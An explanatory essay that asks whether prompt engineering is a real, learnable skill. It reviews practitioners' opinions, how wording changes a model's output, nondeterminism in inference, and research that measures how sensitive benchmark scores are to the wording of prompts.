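# Prompt engineering: learnable skill or superstition?

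## What people disagree about

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to respond to, which can be a single question or many pages of instructions, worked examples and documents. Prompt engineering is the deliberate design and revision of prompts to get a wanted behaviour from a model. People who use these models every day disagree about whether it involves any real skill.

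Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In a commercial product, the user's message shares that space with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before it. Reading a prompt does not retrain the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen afterwards. A good prompt therefore works only by changing the model's input.

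The same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers therefore rarely judge a prompt by one answer. They test it on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share that the model gets right.

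### From few-shot examples to a job title

Prompt engineering took shape in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the task into the prompt instead, without changing the model's parameters. They tried a plain instruction (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

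GPT-3 was trained to continue text rather than to carry out requests, so examples in the prompt helped show it what to do. Developers have since added instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to carry out requests, and this has made examples less necessary.

By early 2023 companies were hiring prompt engineers. Thier (2023), in *Someone with a 'hacker spirit' can earn over $300,000*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was offering $175,000 to $335,000 for a "prompt engineer & librarian". In a later version of the advertisement, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, Anthropic raised the range to $250,000 to $375,000 and described the art of instructing models as "a hybrid between programming, instructing, and teaching". Searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell back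 to 20 or 30, according to Wall Street Journal figures that People Matters repeated.

Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, declared the job obsolete, though Allison Shrivastava, the Indeed economist he interviewed, said the skill was still good to have but was "not an entire title". Some employers still use the title. Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* (2026), a job listing posted in March 2026, offered $300,000 to $405,000. The job market is poor evidence of whether prompt engineering is a real skill, because employers sometimes pay for things that do not work, and a real skill stops being a job once everyone is expected to have it.

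### New information and new wording

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, prompting, for two different activities. Brown and colleagues mention a request that would give even a human assistant trouble, because it leaves open what the table should contain and how it should look. Here it is, followed by two possible revisions:

- Make a table of world records for the 200m dash.
- Please produce a table that lists the world records in the 200-metre sprint.
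- Make a table of world records for the 200m dash. Put men and women in separate sections, give the athlete, time and date for each record, and start with the oldest.

The polite revision changes the wording of the request but keeps its meaning and information. The long revision adds information about the wanted result that no reader could have got from the original. We can expect the long revision to work better without a theory of language models, because it would also work better on a person. If the polite revision scored ten points higher than the original on some benchmark, that would be a rather strange fact about the model.

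Thorsten Ball helped create Amp, a coding agent (a program through which a model reads files, writes code and runs it). His talk *Think Harder* (Ball, 2026) is about giving the model the information it needs. The closest it comes to a trick is the suggestion to ask yourself, while writing, how the model is supposed to know what you mean. Ball compares the model to an experienced engineer who is snatched off the street, put in front of an unfamiliar code base and handed a note about fixing the bug with the upload. The engineer can't tell which bug or which upload the note means. In his longest example, Ball takes two paragraphs to point the model to folders and files, then states constraints that had existed only in his head. Another of his prompts worked despite being full of typos, which suggests that tidy writing matters little, though he didn't try a tidier version for comparison.

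Examples usually count as information. Hashimoto (2023), in *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting*, imagines a calendar program that must extract the date from entries such as "1:1 with Bob tomorrow at 10 AM". An instruction to identify the date leaves open whether "tomorrow" should be returned unchanged or converted to a day of the month, but one example with the answer "tomorrow" settles it. Other additions are harder to classify. "Take a deep breath" is close to pure wording because it contains no facts about any task, while "you are an expert" may hint at the level of answer the user wants.

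### Four claims that people run together

The belief that prompting is a skill contains at least four separate claims:

1. Wording affects output.
2. The effect is predictable before any test.
3. A person can learn to predict the effect, or to produce it.
4. What the person learns carries over to other tasks and other models.

Showing that wording affects output does not show that prompting is a learnable skill, though people often assume it does. Prompts could be like the codes to combination locks. The digits determine whether a lock opens, but nobody can tell by looking which digits will work, practice does not help, and the code for one lock is useless on the next. Suppose two paraphrases of an instruction score 60% and 75% on the same benchmark, the order reverses on a different model, and experienced users guess the winner no better than beginners do. Wording would then matter a great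 deal, but experience would not make people better at choosing it.

Someone who can't predict which of ten phrasings will work best can still find it by running all ten and comparing the results. That person is skilled at testing, and the skill would be just as useful if a random generator had written the phrasings.

All four claims are much easier to accept for information changes. You can predict without an experiment that asking for dates will usually put dates in the table, and the prediction holds for nearly any capable model. People who argue that prompting is or isn't learnable therefore need to specify which kind of change they mean, but few of those who hold the positions below do.

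### Guesswork and ritual

In 2025, a blogger who writes as ava published one of the plainer statements of the sceptical view, *LLM prompt superstitions*. The post was prompted by a conversation among people working in data protection law, one of whom had heard that "Take a deep breath" makes a model check its work more carefully, and that the developers had perhaps planted the phrase on purpose. This reminded ava of children's rumours about secret button sequences in video games. Old search-engine operators, such as quotation marks around an exact phrase, worked the same way for years. But when a prompting tip fails, the user cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck, a new version of the model, or a tip meant for another company's product. Prompting has become "somewhat a randomized slot machine", in ava's words, and is hardly something people can train at. On this view, the wording of a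 prompt may still have large effects, but nobody can learn what they are.

*Prompt as a magic incantation* (2024), another blog post, compares prompting to B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment, in which pigeons fed at fixed intervals, regardless of their behaviour, began to repeat whatever they had been doing when the food arrived. Random sampling strengthens the parallel, because a user who gets a bad answer, adds a phrase and then gets a good one would often have got a good one without the phrase. The post blames the lack of systematic evaluation and recommends controlled trials. That criticism concerns how people formed their beliefs about prompts, and a belief formed this way can still be true, though only testing can show whether it is.

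Amoah argues in *Prompt Engineering Is Mostly Guessing (And That's Okay)* that prompt engineering is "structured guessing with good communication skills". Amoah describes the usual workflow as getting a mediocre answer, adding "think step by step", adding "you are an expert", and adjusting the wording thirteen more times until something usable comes out. As evidence, Amoah cites a request to explain recursion, a procedure that calls itself, through a real-world analogy in under 100 words. One model used nesting dolls, another infinite mirrors, and a third a chef whose recipe refers to itself. But the request left the choice of analogy open, and Amoah says all three answers were correct. Prompting would be a gamble only if users couldn't predict whether an answer would be good, and this example shows only that they couldn't predict which analogy they would get.

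### A skill of experiment

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto agrees with much of the sceptics' complaint but concludes that prompt engineering is a learnable skill. He wrote in April 2023 that most of what people online call prompt engineering is "blind prompting", by which he means crude trial and error with little or no testing and a very superficial knowledge of the subject. He calls proper prompt engineering "a real skill that can be developed based on real experimental methodologies", which in brief means writing several candidate prompts and scoring each on cases with known answers.

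This is a limited claim, because he does not think a competent person can predict which phrasing will work best. He offers three reasonable instructions for the calendar task and says an educated human would do well with any of them, but he tests them because a model might not. He expects little besides the method to carry over to other models. The tests have to be repeated for each one, because a prompt can lose accuracy even on a more powerful model.

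He also passes on some rules of thumb, such as that assertive phrasing beats defensive phrasing and that examples often work best ordered from shortest to longest. He admits he was too lazy to look up the papers behind them, and tells doubtful readers to run the test themselves. The admission is honest, but it also shows how an experimental finding turns into a tip on a web page that leaves out the model and task on which it held.

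### A need that fades as models improve

Others think the question is going away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2022 (quoted by Fore) that he did not expect people to be doing prompt engineering in five years, because they would simply tell the computer in ordinary language what they wanted. Amoah, a sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that newer models infer intent from vague requests and ask questions when something is unclear, so the user mainly needs to define the problem, know the subject and recognise a good answer. On this view, prompt tricks get credit for results that come from domain knowledge. *I don't care about your magic prompts*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, likewise treats context and a sense of what models can do as much more important than phrasing.

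In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and runs the team behind it, discussed prompt engineering in an interview with Diana Hu of the investment firm Y Combinator. Search Engine Journal covered the interview under the title *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, which is blunter than what he said. Cherny said that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" and more about setting Claude a task that seems a little too hard and giving it a way to verify its work, which he called "probably the single most important thing that people do not get right". He said that there is no "one weird trick" and that users should stop listening to influencers who sell one. He recommended working "empirically" by watching where the model struggles and then fixing that. He still listed prompting first among the fixes, which he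 said could be made "either with better prompting" or by supplying instructions, tools or context that the model lacks.

Cherny's main example was a request that Claude rewrite Anthropic's desktop application in another programming language, run the old version on a virtual machine, compare screenshots of the two pixel by pixel, and keep going until it had finished. He offered this as proof that simple prompts suffice. The wording is plain, but the request includes information about the goal, the standard of success, how to check against it and when to stop. So does a prompt that follows the advice The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* quotes from the interview, which is to describe the task, the guardrails and the exit criteria and then leave the model alone. The job was also still running, after a little over two weeks, when he told the story. Cherny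 was talking about his own product, the day after his company had released a new model. He was also talking about programming, where a test or a screenshot can show whether the work is right, and no such check exists for a task like writing a letter of condolence.

He therefore plays down elaborate phrasing and step-by-step instruction. His colleagues Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described how this works in practice in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, a conversation Willison (2026) published the same month. The team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models. Shihipar said removing examples was "extremely helpful" because the model was more creative than the examples. Wu said Anthropic trains Claude to make good assumptions when a user's intent is unclear, but she still advised people to be as specific as they can.

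But the team still needed a series of evaluations to find out which instructions to cut, and Shihipar said of the work, "It's definitely a science". Older models still get the full text, because the short one suits only the most capable models. Simon Willison, a programmer who had long told people to give models examples, said the news rather broke his own picture of prompting, and Shihipar had been surprised too. Both were experienced users, and what they had learned was sound for one generation of models but bad advice for the next. This is evidence against prompting knowledge carrying over between models, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing prompts.

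Shihipar does not think the skill is fading. *Prompt engineering is far from dead* quotes him calling prompting "an incredibly high-leverage skill, like writing or public speaking". The vacancy on Cherny's team also suggests that the skill is still needed. But the duties listed in Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* include writing a separate guide to the quirks of each new model, so whoever took the job would have to relearn part of the skill at every release.

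## How a change of wording changes the output

A prompt affects the output through the calculation that turns the text so far into the next token. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the result by the total for all tokens.

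The software draws a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The token is now part of the input, just as the user's words are. The model can write a correction later, but it can't remove the token.

An early difference can therefore grow. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" or "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Swapping most tokens for a likely alternative changes only the surface of the text, but a few tokens change the course of everything after them. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows that such a token can be as ordinary as a comma. A small Llama model working on a school maths problem wrote "There are 4 friends", added a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for frequent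 tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. They chose this case as an illustration, and they changed the model's internals rather than the prompt, but a rewording that made the model choose "invited" over the comma would presumably have had the same result.

### Why uncertain questions flip

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token. Softmax then reduces to the logistic function:

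p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of the right answer and x is its score minus the score of the wrong one. The quantity x is also the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). A change of wording changes the scores and so changes x. Take a rewording that adds 0.5 to x on three questions:

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
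| −0.2 | 0.3 | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 98.2% | 98.9% |

If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer to the 45% question changes from wrong to right and the answer to the 98.2% question stays right. If it draws at random, the rewording adds about twelve right answers per hundred attempts on each of the two uncertain questions, and fewer than one on the secure question. A rewording would have to lower the log-odds on the secure question by more than 4 to make the wrong answer more probable. The figure of 0.5 is invented, and a real rewording raises the log-odds on some questions and lowers them on others, by different amounts. Still, the arithmetic shows how the same trick can look powerful on hard questions and useless on easy ones.

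*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives the same function in a different way. It treats a prompt as evidence about which concept, roughly which kind of task or behaviour, the model should apply. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept after the prompt equal its log-odds before the prompt plus a term for how much better the prompt fits that concept than the alternatives. Examples in the prompt add to this sum, though each adds less than the one before. As the sum grows, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply around 50%, and then levelling off.

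A change to the information in a prompt is evidence in the everyday sense. On this account, a synonym could also count as evidence if the texts a model learned from tended to continue differently after one word than after the other.

### Chance differences between runs

Random sampling can easily hide or imitate an effect of this size. If a prompt gets the right answer 50% of the time, ten runs of the same prompt will produce seven or more right answers about 17% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 50% and 62% wordings, by the usual statistical standard, requires about 250 runs of each.

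Developers can switch off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, a hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The lab's researchers sent a large Qwen model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to the summary in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

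In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rounding by running the same prompts through the same models on the same hardware, without random sampling, in two number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the benchmark. The differences began where the top two tokens had almost equal scores. With one small model on 100 maths problems, the median gap between those scores was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and about 5.9 where they agreed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such near-ties are frequent in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

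Much of this divergence is harmless. When Du and colleagues had a Qwen model write short programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the pairs matched token for token, but 97.6% gave the same test results. The divergence mattered more in mathematics, where 19% of the model's answers changed between right and wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

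Rounding error alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one. So if the answer changes after a rewording, even at temperature 0, that doesn't show that the model responded to the meaning of the new words. To tell whether the wording mattered, one has to compare the spread of results across wordings with the spread across repeated runs of a single wording.

### One meaning, two inputs

A person reads "Please answer the following question" and "Please address the following question" as the same request, but the model receives different tokens, which become different vectors. No step first translates both into a common meaning. Training may make the two outputs similar, because similar text tends to follow both phrasings, but they need not be identical.

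Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to put a limit on the difference. They treat the model as a continuous function that takes an internal vector h, the model's representation of the prompt at some layer, and returns the log probability of a particular next token y. Call the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line, so the change in output is roughly the slope times the distance:

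log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

Here π is the model's probability and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product on the right can't be larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. This gives the bound:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Rewording can therefore have little effect if the model is insensitive to small shifts at that point (a small gradient) or represents the two prompts in nearly the same way (a small distance). The derivation assumes that the vectors are close enough for the linear approximation to be accurate, and it covers only one token, usually the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

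Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven open models of up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates for multiple-choice questions. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound rose overall. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Paraphrases moved the vectors least, and typing errors usually moved them further than stray spaces and punctuation did, probably because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Liu and Chu report opposite results in their main text and appendix on whether replacing a word moves the vectors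 more than shifting or reordering words.

This explanation is incomplete. A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't produce one. The approximation holds for nearby points, so it is less reliable at a distance of 70. The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, which caps any distance at 2, and a distance of 70 can't have come from vectors scaled that way. Three of the twelve templates also add an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, which is an information change and directly affects how probable a letter is as the next token.

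They also overwrote one prompt's internal vector with the other prompt's partway through the calculation and let the remaining layers run. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the swap, so one wording made the correct letter about twelve times as probable as the other did. Swapping a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, which made the correct letter only about twice as probable under one wording as under the other. This supports the view that the distance between the representations causes the difference in output, though some reduction was to be expected because a later swap leaves less of the first prompt's own processing to affect the output.

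### Wording as a clue to the task

The Taylor analysis covers how far an output can move, but not in which direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study direction in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, using three ideas from cognitive semantics, a branch of linguistics. A frame sets the standard by which the model judges the input, salience is how prominent some information is compared with the rest, and construal is the kind of problem the input appears to pose. They tested each idea on three open models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by changing the instruction while keeping the inputs fixed.

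The test of frames used natural language inference, a task in which the model must label a second sentence (the hypothesis) as following from the first (the premise), contradicting it, or neither. One prompt was a neutral instruction to give the label, and another added a slant: "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false." The slanted prompt raised the share of contradictions that the Qwen model caught from 80.7% to 97.0%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. With an instruction to focus on uncertainty, the model correctly labeled 97.0% of the "neither" cases, up from 89.2% with the neutral prompt, but it caught only 53.6% of the contradictions, and its overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 75.4%.

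In the salience test, the models checked claims against a list of sentences and named the sentences they relied on. An instruction to look for refuting evidence raised the share of false claims that Mistral caught from 10.8% to 29.9%, but lowered the share of true claims it confirmed from 70.7% to 37.7%. Construal had the weakest effect. Presenting a question as a chain of linked facts or as a comparison barely changed the quality of Mistral's answers, and the comparison version made Qwen's answers somewhat worse.

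The instructions in these experiments differ in meaning, so the results provide little evidence about changes in wording alone. Kim and colleagues wrote one version of each instruction and acknowledge that paraphrases would be needed to separate the effect of the meaning from that of the particular words. The results do suggest that a prompt's effects are partly predictable. An instruction to look for contradictions made all three models find more of them, as one would expect, but no one could have predicted from the prompt how large the effect would be or how much it would worsen performance elsewhere.

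### Early doubts about whether models read instructions

Some well-known earlier experiments had suggested that the meaning of an instruction hardly mattered. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, also used language inference, with two possible answers. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting each pair of sentences. Some described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), some asked for a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news, and some inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

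Models learned just as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. Misleading templates did some harm, but no one kind harmed every model. T0++, an early instruction-tuned model, scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. The models still made some use of the prompt, since they did far worse with templates that added no text. Reversing the answer words "yes" and "no" lowered one model's score by 22 percentage points, and even replacing them with "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning.

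In most of these tests, however, the researchers trained the model's parameters on 4 to 256 labelled examples, so it could learn the task regardless of the template's wording. This is very different from typing a request into a finished product.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found something similar for examples inside the prompt. They gave twelve models, including GPT-3, 16 worked examples per task, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes to the examples usually lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples supplied the possible answers, the kind of text to expect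 and the format, while the model had already learned the task in training. Hashimoto's calendar example works the same way, because it shows the form of the answer to a model that can already find a date.

Min and colleagues reported averages over many tasks, all of them classification or multiple choice, and some results differed from those averages. On one set of financial statements, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

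The 2021 paper had assumed that people would behave differently, calling it difficult to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only "instruction" was a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving similar prompts to paid volunteers. Faced with an irrelevant remark, people also guessed the obvious task, scoring 79%, while the models scored between 67% and 83%. The main difference came with misleading instructions, when people did what the instruction asked and most of the models went on judging inference. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied widely from prompt to prompt.

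### What instruction tuning has changed

Instruction tuning teaches models to carry out requests, but it also makes them rely more on the usual meanings of words. A standard test gives a model examples with flipped labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models kept to the ordinary meanings while large ones could follow the flipped examples. Instruction tuning made models better at learning a new labelling from examples, but it strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meanings more. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction-tuned models couldn't follow flipped labels on any dataset, and further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found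 that small models still had this weakness, as none of the open models it tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, learned the flipped labels.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tried the same thing with written definitions. They had models sort political texts into categories, each with a name and a definition, and then moved the definitions to different names. On news reports of protests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model followed the new definitions 10.75% of the time and the original scheme 55.8% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on fewer documents, the figures were 24.5% and 57%.

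Examples worked much better than definitions. When the prompt contained similar texts with their old labels, the Mistral model scored about 0.02 out of 1 against the new scheme. After the researchers relabelled those same texts to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. This doesn't contradict Min and colleagues, who used random labels, because only consistently changed labels indicate a new rule. The model may have done little more than copy the label of the most similar example. On two of the three datasets, with the original labels, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that came from adding examples.

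These results qualify the idea that changing the information in a prompt has predictable effects. New information seems to work reliably when it fills a gap, as a request for dates does, and much less reliably when it contradicts a word's usual meaning. Someone who wants "rally" to cover only gatherings that stay in one place would do better to choose a more exact label or add examples than to rely on a definition. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may be better at following new definitions.

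Equivalent wordings can still produce different results after instruction tuning. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with the untuned versions of the same models. But it didn't consistently make the models less sensitive to whether the answer options were marked with numbers, letters or Roman numerals, and numbers still gave the best results.

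## How sensitive models are to wording

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores vary when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning and information don't. Researchers usually measure it by running the same benchmark with several templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for each question, and comparing the results. Published estimates range from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Some of that range comes from differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from what researchers choose to measure and how they score the answers.

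### Four measures

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the accuracy of the best template minus the accuracy of the worst:

spread = max Aᵢ − min Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the model's accuracy with template i. The spread depends on only two templates, and adding more can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation uses all k templates and their average accuracy Ā:

SD = √[ (1/k) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² ]

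Anyone choosing between models also needs to know whether a new template would change their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this for a pair of templates:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under the other. ρ is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. Researchers usually average ρ over all pairs of templates.

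These three measures all start from accuracy on the whole benchmark, so they miss changes that cancel out. Suppose one template gets questions 1 to 7 right out of ten, and another gets questions 4 to 10 right. Both score 70%, so the spread and the standard deviation are zero, yet six of the ten answers changed between right and wrong. Question-level variance picks this up:

vⱼ = (1/k) × Σ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ)²

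The score sᵢⱼ is 1 if template i gets question j right and 0 if it doesn't, and s̄ⱼ is the average score across templates for that question. The variance is 0 when every template gets the same score and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them get the question right. In the example, the variance averages 0.15 over the ten questions.

A weak model can look stable because a question that it gets wrong under every template also has zero variance. Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), therefore averages the variance only over questions that the model gets right with at least one template.

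### The early figures

Sadrieh summarises several studies from 2023 and 2024 that gave language models a reputation for fragility. Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million instances in total, and found that the paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model, which scored only 9.38% with its worst prompt. Its scores varied slightly more across prompts than those of a model from the same family a tenth of its size (a standard deviation of 0.156 against 0.133), so size alone didn't seem to help.

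The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, not a typical one, and all these models are now several generations old.

### How much comes from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from how the answers were marked. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models from OpenAI and Google on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. They marked the answers in two ways.

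The first scoring method was conventional and mechanical. For multiple-choice questions, it used log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without the researcher reading a response. For questions about stories, it counted the words that the response shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The second method was to give another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the response, and ask whether the response matched the correct answer.

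The difference was very large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and its standard deviation 0.005. (The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge. Twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't lie more than about 0.025 apart, so the table is the better guide.)

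The templates suggest a reason. One has the model reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. The likely next token is then "I", so every option is unlikely at that point, and the most likely option may not be the one the model would name after writing the phrase.

The ranking of the models also became steadier. These are the average rank correlations between templates:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
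|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the mechanical marking already used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either mechanical marking or a judge. So mechanical marking can work without a judge if it accepts every correct form of an answer. Hua and colleagues also retested two older models. For a small Llama 2 chat model, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.018, which suggests that marking also caused some of the early alarm.

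The judge seems reliable. Three students marked a sample of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's on every benchmark except the one about stories, where the students also agreed less with one another. Replacing Gemini with a GPT model as judge made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

This is a strong reply to the early studies, but it doesn't remove the problem. Software often has to read a model's answer without a judge. In an example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), the prompt asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a data format, under the key "answer". When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but put it under the key "My answer is". A judge would mark that as correct, but a program looking for "answer" would find nothing, which for a developer is a real failure caused by wording.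 Log-likelihood scoring is different because few users ever see the probabilities it uses.

Even with the judge, the table shows a correlation of only 0.50 among the four open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The figure of 0.90 for all seven models is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because adding models of clearly different ability makes any ranking more stable. Someone choosing between two similar models on hard questions could still get a different winner by changing the template.

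The hand-marked sample fits Hua and colleagues' argument least well. Gemma-2 answered 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Its answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the remaining 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, so they differed in information as well as wording.

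Hua and colleagues treat these rates as high. Twelve identical verdicts is a demanding standard, because a model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly under each template, independently of the others, would meet it on only 54% of questions. The 52% therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were random, but it does show that a model's average can stay steady while many of its individual answers depend on the template.

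### What averages hide

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School looked for such changes directly. They gave GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, the GPQA Diamond questions and ran every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

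For GPT-4o, "please" raised accuracy on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63. Over the whole benchmark, the effects nearly cancelled. A question counted as passed if the model answered it correctly in most of its runs. By that measure, GPT-4o passed about 4 percentage points more questions with "I order" than with "please", a difference small enough to be chance, while GPT-4o-mini passed about 6 points more with "please". A user who tried both phrases on a handful of questions could easily have become convinced that either one works better.

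Most of the largest changes on single questions are too large to attribute to chance. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. Some large differences would appear by luck among 198 questions, but seventeen of these twenty would remain statistically significant even under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons.

A more serious doubt is whether the runs were independent, as the statistical test assumes. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the variation between runs with the same prompt probably came from the rounding effects described in the previous section. If those effects depend on how busy the server is, they could shift the results of a whole block of runs in the same direction. A second set of 100 "please" runs, made at another time, would have shown how much the results on a question can vary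 with the same wording.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o's answers varied even when the prompt didn't. For roughly a sixth of the questions, it answered correctly in most of its 100 runs with the standard prompt, but not in all of them. Dropping the instruction about the form of the answer hardly changed how many questions each model got right in most runs, but it significantly reduced how many they got right every time. Including that instruction is an information change, and here it made the models more consistent.

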